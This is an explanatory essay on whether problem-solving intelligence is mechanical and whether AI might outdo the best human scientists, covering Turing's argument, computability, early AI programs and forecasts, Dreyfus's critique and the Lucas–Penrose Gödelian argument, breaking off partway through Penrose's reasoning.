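# Is problem-solving intelligence mechanical, and will AI surpass the best human scientists at it?

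## The argument and the ideas it uses

Mechanism about problem-solving is the view that the ability to find correct answers to intellectual problems consists entirely of physical parts working according to laws. In people, those parts are mostly brain cells. If the view is right, other parts that do the same work should solve the same problems, and parts that run faster or are better organized should solve more of them. Many people who accept this go on to predict that machines will one day outdo the best human scientists.

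The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) gave an early version of the argument in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He started from what he called the universality of digital computers. A digital computer can replace any other calculating machine, because a programmer can have it work out what the other machine would print and then print that. So if a brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

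Turing stated three assumptions. The first was that a brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, though the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics that it could not. The second was that the computer would have enough storage and speed, which Turing guessed would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer of his day. The third was that someone could find the right programme. He compared that job to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. He still thought someone would find the programme, and he accepted that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do".

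### The five steps

Turing did not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into five, and each could fail without the others.

1. The ability to solve problems depends on the brain's physical structure and activity. Evidence that some part of the work goes on without the brain, in a soul or a vital force, would defeat this.
2. A fixed step-by-step procedure can reproduce that working; in the usual term, it is computable. To defeat this, a critic needs a brain process that no procedure can match even approximately, and the process has to affect the answers people reach. An uncomputable flicker that made no difference to anyone's reasoning would not count.
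3. The computing power is affordable. This is a separate matter from computability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. If human-level problem-solving were like that, the argument would be correct in principle and useless.
4. People, or a training process that they set going, can find a suitable program or network. The step fails if the right program exists but lies hidden among so many wrong ones that no search ever reaches it.
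5. Nothing stops machines at the human level. A ceiling would defeat this, for instance if machines could learn only from human work and never get beyond it, or if the problems themselves left no room for improvement.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2022) argues that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't match human intelligence. He explicitly leaves physical limits aside. His claim is easier to defend than the forecast that AI will surpass the best human scientists, because it mainly concerns whether problem-solving is computable. A logically possible machine might still cost too much to build, or nobody might ever think of it.

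### Copying a brain and building something else

An engineer who accepts the argument can emulate a particular brain, which means simulating it in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The engineer can also build a different system that solves the same problems using any method that works.

Emulation depends on biological details that are hard to reproduce. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes a single maggot neuron that only signals when the body has stretched too far, yet has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Imitating one biological neuron takes an artificial network with five to eight layers. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and slow-acting chemicals keep changing how they respond. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told the magazine that the 1943 model behind artificial networks, in which each neuron is either on or off, is "complete rubbish" as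 an account of nervous systems.

If Cobb is entirely right, today's networks are bad copies of brains, and anyone who wants a good copy has a lot left to do. But that is no objection to a system that was never meant as a copy. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which visitors from space impress us with their mathematics and poetry and turn out to have only a seething mixture of gases inside. Few people would then stop crediting them with the mathematics. Similarly, chess programs beat world champions without containing anything like a human cortex.

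Building a different system might still work even if the second step fails. If a brain did something uncomputable, a computable method might still reach the same answers. To rule out both routes, a critic has to show that people can solve some class of problems that no procedure can solve.

A good enough copy has to work, because the original works. A builder who makes a new design instead gives up that guarantee, so success depends far more on the fourth step, finding the program.

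### What counts as problem-solving intelligence

The argument concerns only problem-solving intelligence, the ability to find correct answers to well-posed intellectual problems. From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into three kinds. People use analytical intelligence to reason through problems that someone has already stated, creative intelligence to produce new ideas, and practical intelligence to handle everyday situations. Problem-solving intelligence is close to Sternberg's analytical kind, though hard analytical problems often require new ideas too.

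Psychologists who work with test scores tend to stress instead that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman inferred from such correlations a single general factor, now usually called *g*. It would be a mistake to assume without evidence that the same holds for machines, because the general factor describes how scores vary among people, who all have much the same kind of brain. For example, a program can play chess better than any person and be unable to add up a list of prices.

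The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent, human or not. They collected more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

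Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected score in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the agent's intelligence as the sum of its performance across all these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

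No procedure can calculate $K$ in general, so the formula is an ideal that no one can run as a test. It also ignores the resources a system uses. Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", whereas the AI researcher Pei Wang includes scarce knowledge and resources in his. On Legg and Hutter's view, a machine that uses a city's electricity to solve a puzzle is no less intelligent, and its electricity use belongs under the third step. They said in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that they expected disagreement. Their definition is much broader than problem-solving intelligence, which a system may have in one field and lack in another.

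Whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from how well it solves problems. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a scraped knee. They sort objections to the claim that computers could be conscious into three levels: which outputs a system gives for which inputs, what method it uses, and what it is physically made of. Only an objection at the input-output level implies that there are problems a computer can't solve. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living cells, or a particular electromagnetic field, can agree that a computer would get every answer right.

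The philosopher John Searle, a critic of the idea that computers have minds, gives the example of long division in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He and a computer can carry out the same algorithm and get the same quotient, though he does it consciously and the computer does not.

The word "understanding" can refer to an experience or to an ability. When Cobb says that artificial networks "do not understand anything", he could mean that they have no experience of meaning or that they will fail on problems unlike their training examples. Only the second claim bears on what they can solve, and people can test it.

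### Procedures and Turing machines

The second step relies on the idea of a procedure, which logicians made exact in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a procedure. It has a finite number of exact instructions, and it produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity.

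That last condition is vague, and in 1936 Turing replaced it with a precisely defined machine. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that looks at one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and what is on the square under the head.

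The table below adds one to a binary number, with the head starting on the leftmost digit. It follows *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013), with a final rule added for numbers with only ones, which need an extra digit.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find end | 0 | 0 | right | Find end |
| Find end | 1 | 1 | right | Find end |
| Find end | blank | blank | left | Carry |
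| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | stays | Halt |
| Carry | blank | 1 | stays | Halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The head moves right over the four digits, reaches a blank, steps back to the last 1 and enters the Carry state. It changes that 1 to 0, moves left and changes the next 1 to 0. Then it moves left again, finds a 0, writes 1 and halts, after eight steps in total. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve, although none of the six rules refers to numbers or to adding.

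Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other Turing machine from its own tape and does what that machine would do. He explained this universality on the radio. An ordinary computer has it too, within the limits of its memory.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that meets the four conditions. No proof of it is generally accepted, and Turing thought "propaganda" more fitting than proof. The best evidence for it is that Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways and all arrived at the same set of functions.

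The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can work out by rote, and a brain may not work by rote. Writers on AI often infer too much from it. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) argues that the best-known arguments from the thesis to the claim that the mind computes are unsound, and that this claim is an empirical hypothesis. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, including brains, is a separate and still open question, often called the physical form of the thesis. So the second step of the argument needs evidence about brains.

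### Artificial neurons and networks

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are made of units simple enough to calculate by hand. Each unit, called an artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias, and gives an output that depends on the total. In the simplest kind, the output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

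A unit might have three inputs with weights 0.6, −0.7 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. If the first and third inputs are on and the second is off, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the unit outputs 1. If the second input is also on, the total drops to −0.3, and the unit outputs 0.

Suppose 0 was the wrong answer in the second case. A simple learning rule, of the kind Frank Rosenblatt used in his 1958 perceptron, slightly raises the bias and the weight of every active input. Adding 0.2 to each gives weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3. The same three inputs now total 0.5, so the unit outputs 1. It still outputs 1 in the first case.

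In a network, the outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Modern units usually give graded outputs instead of just 0 or 1, and large networks have billions of weights. Designers train them by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error and then adjusts every weight to reduce that error.

All of this is arithmetic, so a Turing machine could do it, very slowly. A trained network solves a problem by following a procedure, although nobody wrote a procedure for that problem. Turing discussed this point in his talk, before such networks were practical. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that people can give orders without knowing what the results will be, just as a gardener can plant a seed without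 understanding germination.

### Two ways to surpass a scientist

"Better than the best scientists" can mean two things, and the evidence for them is very different. Surpassing on a set task means doing a task that someone else has specified better than any human can. Computers have done this many times, for example in chess and Go. The proofs of famous open problems that AI systems produced in 2026 also count, because mathematicians had already posed the problems. Surpassing at the whole research job means also choosing the questions, forming the concepts, running the tests and judging the results better than any human can.

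Set tasks suit machines because they usually come with a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a program can make millions of attempts and learn from the result of each. A scientist deciding what to work on for the next five years has no such check, and it may take decades to find out whether the choice was good. Laboratory science is also limited by the time experiments take, which faster computers don't shorten.

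A mechanist can answer that choosing a question is one more problem, with better and worse answers, and that a brain does it too. That may well be true, but problem-solving intelligence covers only *well-posed* problems, and "what is worth finding out?" is not obviously one of them. A machine could therefore beat everyone at every problem it is given and still depend on people to choose the problems.

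## 1943–1973: the first problem-solving programs and forecasts

The second step of the argument, that a procedure can reproduce what a brain does, got its first mathematical support eight years before Turing's radio talk. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron as a switch that either fires or doesn't. They assumed that it fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active at about the same time, unless any inhibitory input is active. They also assumed that signals are delayed only at the junctions between neurons, and that the wiring never changes.

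On these assumptions, "this neuron is firing" amounts to a logical statement about which neurons fired a moment earlier. A neuron that needs two inputs at once computes "and", one that needs either computes "or", and an inhibitory input supplies "and not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that for every network without loops, a logical formula describes its behaviour. They also proved that for every such formula, there is a network that behaves as it describes, except for formulas that would make a neuron fire when nothing had stimulated it.

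One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their network, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A cold touch that lasts one step therefore fires the "heat" neuron but not the "cold" neuron.

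Networks with loops can keep information about past inputs indefinitely. McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without giving a proof, that a network that can read and write a tape can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

This is weaker evidence about brains than it seems. McCulloch and Pitts knew that activity temporarily makes real neurons more or less responsive, and that learning makes lasting changes to a network. They showed that a fixed network could match the behaviour of a changing one, but wrote that they did not regard this formal equivalence as a factual explanation. The result matters more to someone building a system other than a brain, because it means that simple on-off parts are enough for any behaviour that a person can specify in this logic, though someone still has to write the specification.

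### Turing's forecast and his reply to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

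No program met that standard by 2000, although an ordinary personal computer by then had far more than 10⁹ digits of storage. Language models met it in the 2020s, with much more storage than Turing had assumed.

Turing had expected the program to be the hard part. He cited estimates of the brain's capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and leaned towards the low end. He noted that the machine parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But he wrote only about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write the whole program, even if they threw nothing away.

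Turing therefore suggested writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. Rewards and punishments alone would not be enough, because the amount of information they convey cannot exceed the number given. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

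This idea also helped Turing answer Ada Lovelace's objection that Babbage's engine could not originate anything. He remarked that she had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but that this didn't show there couldn't be one. He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they were taught. When the claim was that machines never surprise anyone, he replied that they often surprised him. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

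That last reply is the most useful one for problem-solving. Every theorem follows from its axioms, and yet finding the proof may take centuries.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view and spent most of the paper answering objections. One objection came from mathematical logic, and philosophers developed it further starting in 1961.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

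In 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs. They ran it on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived theorems about "or", "not" and "implies" from a few axioms. Rapaport notes that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the program after observing how people proved such theorems.

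The program started from the theorem it had to prove and worked back towards the axioms:

1. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the goal if it replaced the letters with other expressions or swapped a symbol for its definition.
2. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies the goal". Proving A would then be enough, so A became a new goal.
3. If the goal had the form "A implies C", it could also look for a known "A implies B", which left "B implies C" to prove, or work from the other end in the same way.
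4. It put the new goals on a list and treated each in turn like the first, until it reached something already known or ran out of time or memory.

Suppose the goal is to prove "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". One axiom is "(p or p) implies p". Substituting not-p for p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

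Proving "p implies p" requires the third method. Since "p implies (p or p)" is a known theorem, it remains only to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is the same axiom as before.

Trying every known statement against every goal would have taken too long, so the program used rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics. It compared the general shape of two statements, for instance how many different letters each contained, and attempted a match only if the shapes were similar. Such a test saves a lot of work but sometimes rejects the statement that would have led to a proof.

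The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* adds that its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says that the three men wrote a short article about their results, listing the program as a co-author, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused to publish it. The better proof is a small but clear counterexample to the strong form of Lovelace's objection, since the programmers had programmed the search without knowing the proof.

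The Logic Theorist is weaker evidence that heuristics were the way forward. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. A mechanical method can settle every question in this simple part of logic, but most of mathematics has no such method.

### The forecasts and what became of them

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the talk as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four forecasts for the next ten years, and Simon added a broader one in the 1960s.

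| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; the later date depends on what counts as important |
| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed date |
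| Most theories in psychology will be "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | 1967 | Has not come true |
| Machines will be capable "of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |

On a generous reading, the theorem forecast came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The AI proofs of 2026 fit the word "important" much better, but mathematicians had stated those problems too, so it is still arguable whether "discover" applies.

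The music forecast was vague from the start. Simon said in the same talk that a competent judge already found a computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length.

Sources disagree about where Simon's twenty-year forecast first appeared. AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, cites his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* cites his earlier *The New Science of Management Decision*. Either way, the forecast had failed by 1985. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines.

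In 1957 Simon and Newell also expected, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people had worked on. This range included ill-structured problems, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague and no known method gives the answer. Much of what scientists do besides solving set problems is ill-structured in this sense.

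The forecast dates may have been so early partly because researchers expected to find out quickly how people think. According to a history of the field quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), most of them believed this would take a matter of years.

### Why search grew unmanageable

A search program has to follow each choice, and then each choice that comes after it. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences, and every further pair of moves multiplies the total by 1,225. The table is based on a computer that examines a million sequences a second, faster than any machine of the 1960s could.

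| Single moves ahead | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster could search less than two single moves further in the same time. The search for a proof grows in the same way. If every goal leads to ten new goals, a program has a thousand to consider after three steps and ten billion after ten.

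Heuristics help by reducing the number of choices. A chess program that considered only the three most promising moves at each turn could look ten moves ahead by checking 59,049 sequences, in well under a second. Identifying those three moves is difficult. A rule against giving away the queen saves a lot of work and is nearly always right, but a program that follows it will miss the rare win that requires a queen sacrifice.

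Newell, Shaw and Simon next wrote the General Problem Solver, which was meant to search selectively in any subject. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. It solved the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle but did not scale up to larger problems. A summary published by Taylor & Francis attributes this failure to combinatorial explosion. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill named the same cause in a critical review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council.

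### Dreyfus's critique

By then the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been saying for years that faster machines and better heuristics would not fix this. The RAND Corporation, a research organization where Newell worked, had hired him to evaluate its AI research. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that the programs solved specific problems but gave no evidence of insight into intelligence.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by stagnation in nearly all of them. He compared calling these successes progress towards intelligence to climbing a tree and claiming to be on the way to the moon. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and a leading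 researcher now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". One AI researcher had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but this did not happen.

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), traced the optimism to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works by on-off operations, like the neurons of McCulloch and Pitts.
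- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain cells are doing.
- The epistemological assumption is that someone can write down formal rules that reproduce skilled behaviour, even if skilled people don't follow any.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts that a programmer could list.

Dreyfus rejected all four. His main evidence against the second was what skilled people report. In one transcript that Simon used, a chess player says he notices that a rook is undefended and only then begins to work through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon put the number of positions that a player considers at well under 100. Dreyfus argued that the player therefore can't have found the rook by checking possibilities one at a time. The whole board had drawn his attention to it, and he started counting out moves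 afterwards. Dreyfus saw no reason for a player who was already searching well unconsciously to switch to a slow conscious search.

Dreyfus also thought that rules could not replace this sense of what matters. A rule applies only in some situations, so a program needs another rule to recognize those situations, then a rule for applying that one, and so on. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation and see what is relevant to it.

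Turing had partly answered this in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished these rules from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that apply to a person's body. A chess player's brain may work according to physical law even if the player follows no rule that anyone could state. Turing also agreed that the nervous system does not work in on-off steps, but replied that a digital machine can approximate a continuous one well enough to give the same sort of answers.

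Dreyfus had a strong case against programs made of hand-written rules but a much weaker one against the view that intelligence is mechanical. He himself allowed that it might be, writing that progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, thought even the narrower case was bad. In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accuses Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm can do something because he can't imagine how one could. Chess gives the objection some support. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Mac Hack searched through moves and used hand-written rules to choose which to examine, the approach Dreyfus thought had stalled. Still,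 according to AGIRecord, the best programs of 1968 were well below master level.

Dreyfus was right that the programs of his time were brittle, that their early successes came from the easy parts of each problem, and that recognizing patterns was central to the harder parts. He quoted two researchers who had pointed out that programs could not yet invent the features they used to recognize things. Neural networks later learned such features from examples. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that they outperformed people in each of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. But those networks run on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong that AI would need an entirely different sort of computer.

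### Which steps the period tested

In these thirty years, researchers mainly tested the fourth step, finding the program. They mostly tried to write the rules and heuristics by hand, which failed for large problems. They did much less to test Turing's alternative, a simple program that learns most of what it needs.

The third step, keeping the required computing power within practical limits, mattered because exhaustive search takes too much computation for large problems, and faster hardware barely helps. But chess masters play well while considering fewer than a hundred positions, even though neurons are slow. A method that needs far less computation must therefore exist, unless part of the work goes on outside the brain.

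Nobody tested the first two steps, because none of these programs was designed to reproduce how a brain works. The programs gave only small hints about the fifth step, whether machines stop at the human level. The Logic Theorist improved on one of Whitehead and Russell's proofs, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

The missed dates are therefore strong evidence that the forecasters misjudged how hard the work was, but only weak evidence that machines can't do it. A computer did beat the world chess champion, for example, about thirty years later than forecast. Simon and Newell's broadest claim had no date, so no missed deadline could refute it. Supporting it required a program that could handle large problems outside a narrow specialty, and in 1973 there wasn't one.

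## From 1961: Gödel's theorem as an argument that minds are not machines

Turing had already answered this objection in 1950. Logicians had proved that any given machine fails on certain questions, and a critic could conclude that human minds are better than machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of similar limits. The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out the objection in full and concluded that mechanism is false.

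If Lucas was right, the second step of the argument fails, because people can do something that no procedure can reproduce. For this reason, Campero and colleagues place Lucas's objection at the input-output level in their list of objections to conscious computers.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system F that can handle adding and multiplying whole numbers cannot prove every truth about those numbers. He did it by constructing a true sentence G that F cannot prove.

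Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula with another number is then a matter of arithmetic, which F can express. He still needed a formula about its own code number, and he could get one like this:

1. Take the formula T, which has a blank for a number x: "Putting x into the blank of formula number x gives something that F cannot prove."
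2. T has a code number too. Call it t.
3. Put t into T's blank, and call the result G. It amounts to the claim that F cannot prove what you get by putting t into the blank of formula number t. But what you get is G itself.

So G is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. F would then also prove that G is provable, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

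F cannot disprove G either, but as Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, this requires a slightly stronger condition than consistency. F must never prove that some number has a checkable property while also proving, for each individual number, that it doesn't.

F itself can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it matters here because a person who claims to know that G is true needs to know that F is consistent.

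### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasoned as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
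3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Adding a device that makes random choices would not exempt a machine from Gödel's theorem. Lucas pointed out that the device could choose only among steps the rules already allow, or the machine would start "proving" falsehoods.

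Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and he then finds its Gödel sentence. Turing had called such a win a "petty triumph" over one machine, since some other machine could give the answer. Lucas replied that a mechanist needs one particular machine that matches the mind, so it is enough to beat whichever one the mechanist names.

Whiteley (1962), in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and everyone else can see that it is true. But nobody would conclude from this that other people are a different kind of thing from Lucas.

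Even if the argument works, it does little to weaken the forecast that machines will surpass the best scientists. Lucas called the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and he expected machines to outdo people at many kinds of mental work. He also allowed that a very complicated artificial system might one day answer Gödel questions correctly. He wrote that such a system would be a mind its builders had created, and no longer a machine.

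### Adding G to the machine

Giving the machine G as a new axiom doesn't remove the limitation, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. A programmer could add that sentence too, and could even automate the process so that the machine adds every sentence in the series. But one finite rule generates the whole infinite series, so the machine with that rule is still a formal system and has a Gödel sentence that is not in the series. Lucas concluded that however the machine is extended, a mind can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

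It is less clear that a person could keep this up. To get past the first infinite series, she treats it as a single system and starts a second series. Later she needs a way to describe a series of series, and then something more complicated. Logicians label these stages with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond infinitely many steps.

Feferman recounts that Turing proved in 1939 that if you start with ordinary arithmetic and keep adding statements of consistency through such stages, you eventually prove every true statement of the form "no number has this checkable property". This includes Gödel sentences. But no procedure fixed in advance can carry out all the stages, so a machine that follows a fixed rule can't do it. Nobody has shown that people can go on without limit either.

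The philosopher David Lewis raised a similar difficulty in 1969. He saw no reason to think Lucas could recognize every truth this process yields, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas answered that he needed only one truth the machine could not produce. That is fair, but he could be sure of that truth only if he knew the machine was consistent.

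### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Suppose the mechanist names a machine that uses ordinary arithmetic plus one extra axiom, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true and ordinary arithmetic is sound, the machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. If the conjecture is false, checking a counterexample in ordinary arithmetic disproves it, so the machine is inconsistent. A person would therefore have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to know whether the Gödel sentence is true. Nobody could do that in 1961, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help.

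Lucas's partial answer was that the machine is supposed to model a human mind, so if the mind is consistent, an accurate model is too. But the mathematician then has to know both that the machine accurately describes her and that she is consistent.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf attacked the first of these in 1967, arguing that a formal system that matched a human mind would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. He thought Lucas had shown only that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or humans could not understand the specification of any system that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write out an enormous sentence, but it is hard to see how they would establish that it was true.

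In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) considers whether she could find out which system she is by having scientists examine her brain. She would then be using information from outside the system, and a machine given the same kind of information could conclude without contradiction that its own Gödel sentence was true. For the argument to work, she would have to discover her own program by pure reasoning, and there is no reason to think anyone can do that.

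The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since people give up a contradiction when they notice it and are not willing to say just anything. He added that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

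But having to assume something doesn't make it true. Lucas himself mentioned that the everyday idea of a set, which mathematicians had taken for granted, turned out to be contradictory.

He also claimed that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. This is doubtful, because the theorem applies to systems whose theorems a procedure can list. A program that sometimes withdraws statements does produce a list, but there may be no procedure for listing just the statements it will never withdraw. Mathematicians who publish proofs and later retract some of them are more like this program than like F.

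### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem about computations that never stop. In his retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's theorem gave him something more.

Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and write $C_q(n)$ for program $q$ running on input $n$. Let $A$ be a procedure for certifying that computations never stop, so that $A(q,n)$ stops only if $C_q(n)$ never does. Since $A(n,n)$ depends on only one number, it is itself one of the numbered programs, say program $k$:

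$$A(n,n) = C_k(n), \quad\text{and so}\quad A(k,k) = C_k(k).$$

If $C_k(k)$ stopped, $A$ would have wrongly certified that $C_k(k)$ never stops. So $C_k(k)$ never stops, and $A$ can't certify that.

Penrose's 1989 argument uses this result:

1. Suppose mathematicians use some procedure $A$ to establish that computations never stop.
2. They can see that $A$ is sound, meaning that it certifies only computations that really never stop. In mathematics nobody has to trust an obscure rule, because every step must come down to something obvious.
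3. They can therefore see that $C_k(k)$ never stops.
4. $A$ can't certify this, so $A$ is not the procedure that they use.

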